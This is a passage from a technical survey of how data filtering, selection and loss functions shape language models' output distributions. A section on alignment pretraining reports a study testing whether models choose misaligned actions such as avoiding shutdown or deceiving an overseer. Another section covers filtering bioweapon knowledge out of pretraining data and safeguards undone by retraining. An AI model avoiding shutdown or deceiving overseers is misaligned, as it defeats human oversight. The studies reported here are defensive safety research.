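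The average reward under the new target is E[r²] / E[r], which equals the old average plus Var(r) / E[r]. The average therefore rises only if the rewards vary. For example, if two answers are equally likely and have rewards of 0.1 and 0.9, the new target gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.82.

However, the target depends on where the rewards' zero point is set. Adding 1 to both rewards changes the target to 0.37 and 0.63, even though the difference between the rewards stays the same. Exponential weights, exp(r/τ) with a temperature τ, avoid this problem because an added constant cancels when the target is normalised. The resulting target is called the tilted distribution.

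A lower temperature τ gives more weight to examples with high rewards but reduces the effective sample size. If the rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the effective sample size is a fraction exp(−s²/τ²) of the original, which is 37% at τ = s and 1.8% at τ = s/2.

### Replacing one reference answer by a neighborhood

Translation data typically provide one reference answer per input. Plain likelihood training then treats every other answer as equally wrong, whether it differs by one word or is nonsense. Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, replaced the reference y* by a distribution over all answers y:

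q(y | y*) = exp(r(y, y*) / τ) / Σ exp(r(y′, y*) / τ), with the sum over all answers y′.

The reward r(y, y*) measures how close an answer y is to the reference y*. In the experiments, it was minus the number of edits needed to turn one into the other. As τ approaches 0, all the probability moves to the reference, which gives ordinary likelihood training.

The target is sensitive to the temperature τ because the number of possible answers grows with the number of edits. Suppose there are 20 answers one edit away from the reference and 200 answers two edits away, and ignore the rest. At τ = 0.25, the reference has 70% of the probability. At τ = 0.5, it has only 14%, and the answers two edits away together have 50%.

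At each training step, the program draws an altered answer from q and trains on it as if it were the reference. Norouzi and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus has the same ideal solution. Their method minimises the forward KL divergence and samples from q, which stays fixed, whereas reinforcement learning minimises the reverse KL divergence and has to sample from the model as it changes.

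In speech recognition, the share of wrongly recognised speech sounds fell from 22.2% to 19.9% at τ = 0.9, then rose to 20.4% at τ = 1. In English–French translation, the average BLEU score rose from 36.50 to 36.91 at τ = 0.85, then fell to 36.57 at τ = 0.95.

At τ = 0.9, the speech model almost never saw a correct transcript, because the program usually made several random edits to a sequence of 20 sounds. Surprisingly, the training still helped, perhaps because a search for the most likely output avoids scattered errors, as in the earlier example of misspelled stories. The translation experiment did use such a search, called beam search. A model that matched the target perfectly would make those random errors when sampled, and replacing a word at random rarely gives a valid paraphrase. The results therefore support the method for producing one best answer, but not for producing varied answers.

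*Softmax Q-Distribution Estimation for Structured Prediction* (2017) argues that the target is a heuristic, and that even unlimited data don't guarantee that the model will make the best decision for the chosen reward. The paper proposes a corrected target that does guarantee this in the limit of unlimited data.

### Removing hazardous knowledge from pretraining data

Pretraining corpora are too large for people to read, so developers filter them with keyword rules and small classifiers. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such filtering can keep a model from learning about biological weapons. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because users can retrain them and undo safeguards added after pretraining. Earlier safeguards typically failed within a few hundred steps of such retraining.

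A language model first extracted a list of key terms from 24,453 biology papers and other documents on sensitive topics. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the corpus, passed without further checks. The full pipeline sent the rest to a classifier, and filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training in total. A stricter version dropped every document with two or more of the terms, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

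O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering out text on hazardous biology. The filtered models did poorly on questions about that subject, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of hazardous text, more than ten times as much as models with the best existing safeguards did. But they could still use hazardous information that a user or a search tool placed in the prompt, and no defense the team tested withstood this combined with retraining.

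Filtering worked here because the unwanted outputs require specialised facts, which a model can't easily reconstruct from the rest of its data. Insults and bad judgment require much less information, and the evidence on them is less favourable to filtering.

### When bad data help

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of filtered web text, to which they deliberately added toxic posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data. They then tried several ways to make the trained models less toxic.

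One was steering, which uses a simple classifier to find a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to toxicity, then shifts the activations away from it as the model generates text. The team also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 for two sets of prompts, and the cross-entropy on ordinary web text as a check for damage to the model.

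| Treatment | Pretraining data | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| | 10% toxic | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | Clean | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| | 10% toxic | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | Clean | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| | 10% toxic | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| DPO | Clean | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
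| | 10% toxic | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The model trained on toxic posts was more toxic than the clean model before treatment, as the weighted-target formula predicts, but less toxic after both models received the same treatment. The proposed explanation is that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity with directions it also uses for other concepts, so steering can't target toxicity precisely. Consistent with this, classifiers detected toxicity slightly more accurately from the activations of the model trained on toxic posts than from those of the clean model. With steering, the benefit was largest at about 10% toxic data.

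The evidence is limited because the models are small and those with toxic data trained on more text in total. Strong steering also did more damage to the model trained on toxic posts, so the most dramatic figures overstate its advantage. The toxic data still helped with weak steering and DPO, which are fairer comparisons because the cross-entropies are almost equal.

### Adding good examples

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared removing unwanted text about AI systems with adding text of the opposite kind. Much of the text about AI describes it deceiving people or seeking power, and a model that learns from such text may imitate this behavior when told in a prompt that it is an AI assistant.

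The team trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, plus any added text. For one model, they used a keyword filter to remove about 9% of the documents and replaced them with repeated documents from the rest of the corpus. Two others trained on the unfiltered corpus plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, showing AI systems behaving either badly or well in difficult situations. The test had 4,174 questions, each with one acceptable and one misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving an overseer. The synthetic documents covered situations from the questions based on articles, but not from those based on textbooks.

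| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than filtering, including on the textbook questions. In the formula, the effect depends on the share of documents within the relevant context rather than the whole corpus, which may explain why 1% of the data could have such a large effect. If 45% of the documents in that context show the misaligned action, adding four good documents for each existing one reduces the share to 9%. Removing all text about AI leaves no examples in that context, so the model has to generalise from other text.

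The effect persisted after all four models went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model with good examples 9%. The model with added bad examples also chose it less often than the unfiltered one, which fits the finding by Li and colleagues that later training can correct a behavior more easily if the earlier training data included many examples of it.

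Adding good examples only in a final billion tokens worked nearly as well as adding them throughout pretraining. Without the special prompt, the rates of misaligned choices after the later training were 15.2% and 13.2%, respectively. Scores on seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points on average.

These results show which of two written options a small model picks, not how a capable system would act. Random guessing would give 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% isn't strong evidence of a harmful tendency. The drop to 9% is far too large to come from guessing, but Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so smaller differences in the table should be read with caution. Another option is to keep the bad documents and label them as bad, so the model can learn about them without imitating them.

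### Training a model on its own selected outputs

Selection can also happen after a model produces its outputs. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four images for each request, and users choose one to enlarge. The public data set JourneyDB collects the chosen images, so later models may learn from them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when this cycle of generation, selection and training repeats.

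In their model of the process, a user sees K outputs and picks each with a probability proportional to exp(r), where r is its reward. The next model trains by likelihood on the picks. When K is large, one round turns the current distribution p_t into

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) exp(r(x)) / Σ p_t(x′) exp(r(x′)).

After t rounds, the target is the starting distribution multiplied by exp(t·r) and normalised, which is the tilted distribution with temperature 1/t. Repeated selection therefore acts like reinforcement learning in which the penalty for leaving the starting model weakens each round, although the model is never trained directly on the rewards. When K is small, the distribution changes more slowly, because one round can multiply an output's probability by at most K.

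Ferbach and colleagues prove that the process converges to the starting distribution restricted to the outputs with the highest reward. Whether this harms diversity depends on how many outputs tie for that reward. Suppose three outputs start with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 and have rewards 1, 1 and 0. After three rounds the probabilities are 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, and in the limit they are 1/3, 2/3 and 0. This limit is the filtered distribution, because the first two outputs keep their original proportions. But if the second output has a reward of 0.9 instead of 1, the first is 74 times as likely as the second after 50 rounds, and its probability eventually approaches 1. A verifier that only accepts or rejects creates exact ties, but a score for beauty or style rarely does.

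Experiments with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, show the same tendency. In each round, the model produced 50,000 images and trained on 2,500 selected from them. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, airplanes dominated the output within ten rounds. When the reward was instead the classifier's confidence in its chosen class, no class was explicitly favored, but the class proportions still became more and more unequal because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others.

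Mixing in real data limits the loss of diversity. When two thirds of the images in each round were real, the classes stayed roughly balanced, and the reward still rose before levelling off. The theory bounds the KL divergence from the model to the original data when selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of candidates per choice. With four candidates and 10% selected outputs, the divergence never exceeds 0.41 nats, however many rounds follow.

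*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) studied malicious users who distort the choice of training examples, and found that a limited amount of real data didn't repair the damage. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied users whose tastes shift towards what the model shows them. Without outside data, the process ends with a single output, the one that gained an early advantage. With enough outside data, it reaches the same mixture of outputs from any starting point.

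### Losing variety through noise alone

Repeatedly training a model on its own samples can reduce variety even if nobody selects among them. Suppose a model gives two equally good answers a probability of 0.5 each, and each round we draw ten samples and set its probabilities to the observed frequencies. Each answer is as likely to gain probability as to lose it, but the chance that two new samples differ falls by a tenth per round on average, from 50% at the start to about 6% after 20 rounds. If an answer is missing from all ten samples, its probability becomes zero and it never returns.

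This can happen even with a perfect verifier. In the five-answer example, y₁ has a probability of 0.20 after filtering, so there is an 11% chance that it doesn't appear among ten valid samples.

Huang and colleagues proved a version of this result for neural networks in October 2026. In their setup, the model repeatedly generates outputs and takes an ordinary gradient step to make them more likely. The expected parameter change is zero because the model is already the best fit to its own distribution, but any particular sample still moves the parameters. If entropy is a concave function of the parameters along every possible step, the decreases in entropy outweigh the increases, so expected entropy falls.

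The theorem requires entropy to be concave in the model's parameters, so it doesn't show that every network must lose entropy at every stage of training. Entropy is always concave in the probabilities themselves, which is why the ten-sample example loses variety on average at every stage, but it need not be concave in a network's parameters. Even for a coin whose only parameter is the log-odds of heads, it is concave only while the probability of heads is between about 18% and 82%.

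Experiments suggest that the effect occurs in at least one language model. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on its own answers to school mathematics problems, without selecting among them, and the model's entropy drifted downwards. They then reversed the training signal, so that each step made the sampled answers less likely. This penalises common answers most often and should encourage variety. Entropy rose in many steps, but occasional large drops outweighed the increases.

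When the condition holds, the guaranteed loss per step grows with the square of the step size and shrinks as the number of samples increases, so smaller steps and larger batches slow the drift. A fixed data set prevents the drift from building up, because later training can correct a random error instead of taking it as the new target.

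## What happens when the loss itself is changed?

The loss also affects what a model learns from a fixed data set. It assigns a penalty to each training token based on p, the probability the model gives that token. In likelihood training, the penalty is −log p. Any penalty that shrinks as p grows will make the training tokens more likely, but most such penalties have a different target distribution from −log p.

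### Each loss has its own best answer

Suppose the next token in some context is A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. If the model gives token x the probability Q(x), its average loss is

0.6 · ℓ(Q(A)) + 0.3 · ℓ(Q(B)) + 0.1 · ℓ(Q(C)),

where ℓ is the loss and the three probabilities sum to one. At the best answer, moving a little probability from one token to another gains nothing. The product of P(x) and the slope of ℓ at Q(x) must therefore be equal for all tokens that keep some probability.

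- For −log p, the slope is −1/Q(x), so P(x)/Q(x) is the same for every token. Both distributions sum to one, so Q equals P: 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.
- For −p^0.5, the slope is −0.5/√Q(x), so Q(x) is proportional to P(x)². The squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing them by their sum gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.
- For −p, the average loss is minus a weighted average of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with the model's probabilities as the weights. That average is largest when A has all the weight, so the best answer is A every time.

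*How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?* (Lin and Ie, 2026) proves the general rule. For −p^a with a between 0 and 1, the expected loss is lowest when the model gives each x a probability proportional to P(x)^(1/(1−a)). A perfect likelihood-trained model would produce the same distribution when sampled at temperature 1 − a. The loss −p^0.5 thus corresponds to temperature 0.5, and −p to temperature 0. If a model could fit its target perfectly, these losses would achieve nothing that changing the temperature couldn't, so any advantage has to come from how an imperfect model learns.

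A loss is strictly proper if predicting the true distribution is the only way to minimize its average. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) applies this condition to language models. Lin and Ie show that −log p is the only strictly proper loss in their family, but there are others outside it. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) analyses a power loss with an extra term that depends on the whole predicted distribution. One case is the Brier score, 1 − 2p + Σ Q(x)². In the example, always predicting A now gives an average loss of 0.80, while predicting the true distribution gives 0.54.

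### Which tokens the model learns from

The loss also determines how strongly each token changes the model. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the size of the gradient on the correct token's logit, which is its score before conversion to a probability. If the model gives the correct token probability p, this gradient is 1 − p under the loss −log p and p(1 − p) under the loss −p. When p is 0.01, the gradient is 0.99 under −log p but only 0.0099 under −p. When p is 0.5, the two are much closer, at 0.5 and 0.25.

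Unlikely tokens may be what the model needs to learn, or they may be errors. Lin and Ie analyse how long a model takes to learn an answer that starts with a small probability p₀. The time grows like log(1/p₀) when the loss is −log p and like 1/p₀ when it is −p. If p₀ is one in a million, these quantities are about 14 and a million. But a model trained with −log p also memorises wrong answers faster. When Lin and Ie corrupted 20% of the answers in a set of questions about company finances, models trained with −log p lost 6 to 7 points, while those trained with a loss based on p^0.25 lost less than one.

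### Earlier alternatives

Unlikelihood training is one of several older methods that sharpen the target. Welleck and colleagues proposed it in 2019 to reduce repetitive loops. It keeps the −log p term for the training token and adds a −log(1 − p) term for tokens that should become less likely, such as words already used in the text.

MixCE combines forward and reverse cross-entropy. The reverse part requires the unknown data probabilities, so in practice the method multiplies each token's contribution to ordinary training by η + (1 − η)p, where p is the model's probability for that token. At η = 1 the loss is −log p, and at η = 0 training has the same effect as minimizing −p.

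Like loss truncation, TaiLr aims for a small total variation distance from the data. It multiplies each token's contribution to the loss by p / (γ + (1 − γ)p), where p is the model's probability for that token. This weight is close to 1 when p is well above γ and close to 0 when p is well below it. Verine and colleagues show that the distribution that minimizes this loss differs from the data distribution. In the three-token example with γ = 0.1, it is 1.33 · P(x) − 0.11, so any token with a true probability below 1/12 would get zero probability. With a more realistic γ of 10⁻⁵, this happens only to tokens rarer than roughly one in 100,000.

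The same derivation gives the best answer for each method:

| Loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log p | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Unlikelihood, with C unwanted | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| MixCE, η = 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| TaiLr, γ = 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| −p^0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| −p | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Unlikelihood training only halves the probability of C, because the data still contain it. The loss −p^0.5 has the same effect as GOLD, a 2021 method that multiplies each token's contribution by √p. When Verine and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model to write stories, GOLD raised precision, the share of stories that are plausible, from 81.4% to 99.3%, but lowered recall, a measure of their variety, from 8.9% to 0.2%.

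### Strong and weak starting models

Li and colleagues argue that how much a model already knows about a task determines which loss works best for fine-tuning. They measured this knowledge by the average probability the model gave to the training answers before fine-tuning. This was about 0.8 for mathematics and 0.5 for medical questions, but only 0.01 for puzzles about words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters.

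On mathematics, where the models were already strong, −p beat −log p by a wide margin. The table shows average scores on five tests, with one column for a version of −log p that ignores tokens with a probability below 0.2.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | −log p | −log p without unlikely tokens | −p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.3 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.5 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 19.1 |
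| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.0 | 17.0 | 32.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.2 | 22.7 | 38.2 | 36.5 |

On medical questions, the two losses produced scores less than two points apart for all four models. On the puzzles, −log p was far better. Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% of them when trained with −log p and none when trained with −p.

The explanation is that the training tokens a strong model rates least likely are often noise, such as one writer's odd phrasing of a step. On mathematics, the least likely 10% of tokens caused most of the damage from −log p. Training on only the most likely 10% beat ordinary fine-tuning on all tokens, with every loss used. A weak model gives almost every correct token a low probability, so a loss that ignores low-probability tokens teaches it very little. The best exponent changed accordingly. For mathematics, scores rose until a was about 1 and then stayed level, while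 for the puzzles the lowest value tested, 0.1, was best.

Li and colleagues also prove, under simplified assumptions, that training with −p initially improves a strong model faster than training with −log p, and that the reverse is true for a weak model. However, they measure improvement by the probability of sampling the true token, which is the quantity that minimising −p maximises. For strong models, the proof is therefore less informative than the experiments.

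Temperature may account for part of the gain on mathematics. On a standard set of problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 51.9% after fine-tuning with −log p and 68.5% with −p. Karan and Du had gained about as much with the same model by sampling at a low temperature, without fine-tuning. The set-ups differ, but training with −p pushes the model toward the distribution that a temperature of zero produces, so the similar gains are unlikely to be a coincidence. Temperature can't explain the results on the puzzles, where −p failed because the model never learned the task.

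### Cross-entropy as reinforcement learning

In a policy gradient, the standard update in reinforcement learning, the log-probability of a sampled output changes in proportion to its reward. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, show that ordinary likelihood training has the same form if each token counts as a complete output. If y is the correct token, then

∇ log Q(y) = Σ Q(x) · r(x) · ∇ log Q(x),

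where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, r(y) = 1/Q(y), and r(x) = 0 for every other token. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.01. The model would sample it once in 100 attempts, but the reward would then be 100, so the average push is as strong as if the model had sampled it every time. With a constant reward of 1 for the correct token, the sum becomes the gradient of Q(y), which corresponds to the loss −p. The two losses thus differ only in whether a correct but unlikely token earns a larger reward.

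Wu and colleagues replaced the reward for the correct token by

(1/p)^((1 − p)^β).

Setting β to 0 gives ordinary likelihood training. A negative β raises the reward and sharpens the model's distribution, while a positive β lowers the reward and flattens it. The tested values are mild. A β of −0.25 increases a token's contribution by at most 14%, and a β of 0.5 reduces it by at most 19%. In the three-token example, the best predicted probabilities would be 0.61, 0.30 and 0.09 at β = −0.25, and 0.60, 0.30 and 0.11 at β = 0.5.

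Some variants also gave rewards to wrong tokens. One gave a reward of −0.1 to every wrong token outside the model's 100 most likely. This adds a tenth of those tokens' total probability to the loss and strengthens the push against each of them by about 10%. Another variant gave +0.1 to the wrong tokens among the top 100, to preserve plausible alternatives.

The team trained five models with 1 to 20 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. It then trained three of them on another 100 billion tokens with more reasoning content, followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics. During pretraining, the loss settings clearly changed the models' entropy but barely changed their perplexity, which fits the small shifts in the best answers. The smallest model gained nothing from a sharper distribution. Its average score on 19 tests was 31.4 for β = −0.25, 31.6 for ordinary training and 31.1 for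 β = 0.5. Larger models benefited more, and with the additional training β = −0.25 consistently beat ordinary training.

The models with 4 and 10 billion parameters did better after reinforcement learning if they had started with the sharper distribution, even though a flatter one makes a model try more kinds of solutions. The sharper models had higher average accuracy, majority-vote accuracy and pass@64 than the models trained with β = 0.5. The flatter models lost their entropy early in reinforcement learning, and their answers became much shorter. Penalising unlikely wrong tokens also helped, most clearly in the 10-billion-parameter model, where it beat ordinary training.

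Much of a flat distribution's extra entropy may come from tokens that no good solution contains. If so, removing that entropy would make useful attempts more common without ruling out alternatives. The sharper models did have higher pass@k in mathematics and programming before reinforcement learning, so they hadn't lost coverage.

### Why fine-tuning narrows a model

Fine-tuning with −log p usually makes a model's answers to the same prompt more alike, which may seem odd because this loss minimises the "mass-covering" forward KL. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* offers an explanation based on an exact result about models that have finished training.

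Imagine multiplying all of the model's internal scores by a number slightly above or below 1. If training has reached an optimum, this can't reduce the average loss to first order. It follows that the average score of the tokens in the data equals the average score of tokens drawn from the model's own predictions. The cross-entropy is the logarithm of the softmax's normalising sum minus the former average, and the entropy is the same logarithm minus the latter. The two are therefore equal:

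average entropy of the model = its average training loss = entropy of the data + remaining forward KL.

A likelihood-trained model that can't match its data is too uncertain on average. In OLMo 2, a family of openly documented models, each model's entropy closely matched its loss on the data it was last trained on. Fine-tuning still lowered the entropy, because the fine-tuning answers vary less than web text. Much of the lost diversity may therefore come from accurately imitating less varied data.

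Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, give two other reasons: the model neglects rare patterns in the fine-tuning data, and it forgets what it learned in pretraining. They compared losses designed to prevent this. One of them, focal loss, comes from image recognition and multiplies −log p by (1 − p)^γ, which gives less weight to tokens that the model already predicts well. Focal loss also flattens the target distribution. With γ = 1, the probabilities that minimize the loss in the three-token example are 0.53, 0.34 and 0.13.

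Another loss, GEM, was derived from game theory in 2024, but Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that it is equivalent to computing the ordinary loss after lowering the model's temperature to some β below 1. Training therefore makes the cooled model match the data, so the model is flatter than the data at temperature 1. At β = 0.5, the optimal probabilities in the example are 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, which a perfect likelihood-trained model would produce at temperature 2. Klypa and Cherednichenko argue that training with GEM still differs in practice from sampling a likelihood-trained model at a higher temperature, because fine-tuning stops long before it reaches this optimum. Their own loss, TOFU, combines GEM with focal weighting.

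Six models were fine-tuned on a common set of instructions. The table shows the results for Mistral-12B on two kinds of open-ended tasks. Overlap measures, from 0 to 100, how much answers to the same prompt share words and phrases, so a lower score means more diverse answers. A language model rated quality from 0 to 5.

| Training | Stories: overlap | Stories: quality | Short prompts: overlap | Short prompts: quality |
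|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 11.4 | 3.9 | 12.7 | 3.8 |
| −log p | 22.5 | 4.8 | 44.5 | 4.2 |
| Focal loss | 16.8 | 4.7 | 29.3 | 4.1 |
| GEM | 14.3 | 4.6 | 27.7 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 12.7 | 4.6 | 21.2 | 4.0 |
| λ-PR | 3.7 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

Ordinary fine-tuning roughly doubled the overlap for stories and more than tripled it for short prompts. TOFU reversed most of this increase, but quality fell by 0.2 points. The comparison doesn't include the ordinary model at a higher temperature, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement requires a new loss.

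The drawback can be larger for problems with a right answer. TOFU raised the share of school mathematics problems that Qwen-2.5-Math-7B solved in at least one of several attempts from 81.7% to 88.0%, but the average success rate of a single attempt fell from 60.1% to 46.8%.

### Training for recall

Verine and colleagues designed λ-PR, the loss in the last row of the table, to increase recall. It weights tokens as TaiLr does but ignores any token whose probability is already above a limit, so the model doesn't become more confident about that token. They also reversed GOLD by multiplying each token's contribution by p^(1−α) with α above 1, which gives unlikely tokens more weight. By the earlier derivation, the target is then the data distribution at temperature α.

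Training towards a flatter target could work better than raising the temperature of a finished model, because it raises only the rare tokens that occur in the data. On programming problems, the evidence is mixed. Since recall here is pass@100 minus pass@1, adding precision gives pass@100:

| Model | Loss | Precision (pass@1) | Recall | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-1B | −log p | 42.0 | 36.6 | 78.6 |
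| | Reversed GOLD, α = 1.4 | 30.1 | 46.1 | 76.2 |
| | λ-PR | 6.4 | 48.1 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | −log p | 8.8 | 39.0 | 47.8 |
| | Reversed GOLD, α = 1.4 | 8.2 | 43.4 | 51.6 |
| | λ-PR | 8.3 | 42.1 | 50.4 |

Both losses raised the recall measure for both models. But Olmo-1B solved fewer problems in 100 attempts than after ordinary training, so its higher recall score reflects only a lower pass@1. The larger model did gain coverage and lost little precision.

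In story writing, λ-PR raised Olmo-1B's recall from 8.9% to 12.6% with no loss of precision. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, recall rose from 4.4% to 26.9%, but precision fell from 83.3% to 57.1%. This drop in precision agrees with the low quality that Klypa and Cherednichenko measured. Verine and colleagues note that their losses can be less stable than −log p.

### What survives reinforcement learning

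A loss that looks best after fine-tuning may not be best after the reinforcement learning that often follows. In *SED-SFT*, Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) fine-tuned two models on 20,000 examples with different losses, then trained all the resulting models with the same reinforcement learning on mathematics. One of the losses, DFT, weights each token's loss by the token's probability, which makes the loss essentially −p.

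The proposed loss adds (p − ½)² to −log p, but only at positions where the model is unsure what comes next. In the main setting, these are the 30% of positions where the two most likely tokens have the least combined probability. When p is above one half, the extra term discourages the model from becoming certain where a solution could continue in different ways. Below one half, it pushes p up, as ordinary training does.

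The table shows average scores on eight mathematics tests. Overlap is for the Llama model's answers to competition problems.

| Loss | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: fine-tuned | Then RL | Llama-3.2-3B: fine-tuned | Then RL | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log p | 43.3 | 56.0 | 22.3 | 35.7 | 43.1 |
| DFT | 54.2 | 55.4 | 25.4 | 31.0 | 51.3 |
| GEM | 40.9 | 55.5 | 20.6 | 32.7 | 38.5 |
| SED-SFT | 42.3 | 57.2 | 22.0 | 37.7 | 35.6 |

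DFT clearly scored highest after fine-tuning, as Li and colleagues would predict for strong models. But reinforcement learning added only about one point to its Qwen score, and DFT then finished last for both models. Reinforcement learning also sharpens a model, so it can provide much of DFT's gain, but it has trouble recovering alternatives that DFT has removed. GEM's answers were more varied than those from ordinary training, but its final scores were lower. Chen and colleagues suggest that GEM also encourages variety at positions where only one token is right.

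The advantage of SED-SFT is uncertain because it depends heavily on one setting. Applying the extra term to 30% of positions gave the Llama model a 2-point gain over ordinary training, but applying it to 20% or 50% left the model within 0.1 points of ordinary training.

Wu and colleagues found that a sharper distribution helps reinforcement learning, but DFT most likely fails because it sharpens the distribution far more than their loss does. Their setting changes each token's weight by at most 14% and barely changes which distribution minimizes the loss, while DFT's loss, −p, is minimized by putting all the probability on a single token. The stage of training also differs, since Wu and colleagues changed the loss throughout pretraining.

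### Label smoothing

All of these losses treat the one token in the training text as the correct answer. Another approach replaces that token with a soft target, a distribution over several tokens. Label smoothing, the simplest version, takes a probability of ε from the training token and spreads it evenly over the whole vocabulary. The expected loss is then lowest when the model predicts each token x with probability (1 − ε)P(x) + ε/V, where P(x) is the token's true probability and V is the vocabulary size.

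Label smoothing keeps the loss from pushing the model towards complete certainty, which makes training stable. But the added diversity is mostly useless, because nearly every token in the vocabulary is wrong in any given context. With ε = 0.1, a model that matched the target perfectly would draw one token in ten uniformly at random. Its output would resemble the earlier stories with one word in ten misspelled.

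Label smoothing does much less harm when software searches for likely outputs or samples at a low temperature. Suppose only three tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 are acceptable, and the others have a combined probability of 10% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, their combined probability falls below one in a million, because each is so unlikely on its own.

### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

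In distillation, a teacher model supplies the soft targets for a student model, so the extra probability goes to tokens that are plausible under the teacher's distribution. Developers choose a divergence, usually forward or reverse KL, to compare the student's next-token probabilities with the teacher's. They separately choose where the texts used for this comparison come from. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the texts and the teacher evaluates each token. The student can then learn to continue from its own mistakes, which rarely occur in texts generated by the teacher.

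Forward KL on the teacher's texts is the closest to ordinary likelihood training. The earlier entropy result applies with the teacher in place of the data: at an optimum, the student's average entropy equals the teacher's plus the remaining divergence. A weak student is therefore more varied than its teacher, but it also produces more tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. Reverse KL penalises such tokens heavily, and *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) reports that recent methods favour it because it performs better. It also finds that the students often become more confident than their teachers.

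On-policy distillation usually combines the student's own texts with reverse KL, so either could be responsible for a loss of diversity. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* tested all four combinations of text source and divergence, using three larger teachers and a student of 0.6 billion parameters. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whoever wrote the texts. Using the student's own texts raised entropy slightly, by a third to a half as much as the divergence changed it. The loss of diversity is therefore caused by reverse KL.

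The narrowing affects the positions where variety matters most. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model's next-token prediction was highly uncertain, with an entropy of at least 1 nat, on competition problems. This happened at 18.5% of the teacher's tokens but only 6.8% of the student's after on-policy distillation. In mathematics, a solution could often take different routes at these positions.

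Reverse KL can also be unstable when the teacher is uncertain. In a toy experiment with 80 possible tokens, Jin and colleagues trained a student by sampling one token at a time and using the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the student's as the reward. The student's most likely token changed about 7 times during training with a confident teacher and about 84 times with an uncertain one. Some of this instability comes from learning from a single sampled token, and comparing the full distributions would reduce it.

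The remedy adds forward KL wherever the teacher's entropy is above 0.8 nats and uses reverse KL alone elsewhere. For a 4-billion-parameter student, average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose by 1.8 points and pass@8 by 5.1 points. The larger gain in pass@8 suggests that the student recovered some of the teacher's alternative solutions.

Stability also depends on how far apart the student and the teacher are. Huang and colleagues compare on-policy distillation with ordinary training on answers sampled from the teacher. When the student already matches the teacher, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is zero for every answer, so on-policy distillation leaves the student unchanged. Training on the teacher's answers still moves it at random. When the student often writes answers that the teacher considers nearly impossible, the log-ratios become very large, and the random error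 in on-policy updates can exceed that of ordinary training by any factor. It would therefore make sense to train a distant student on the teacher's answers first and switch to its own once the two models are closer.

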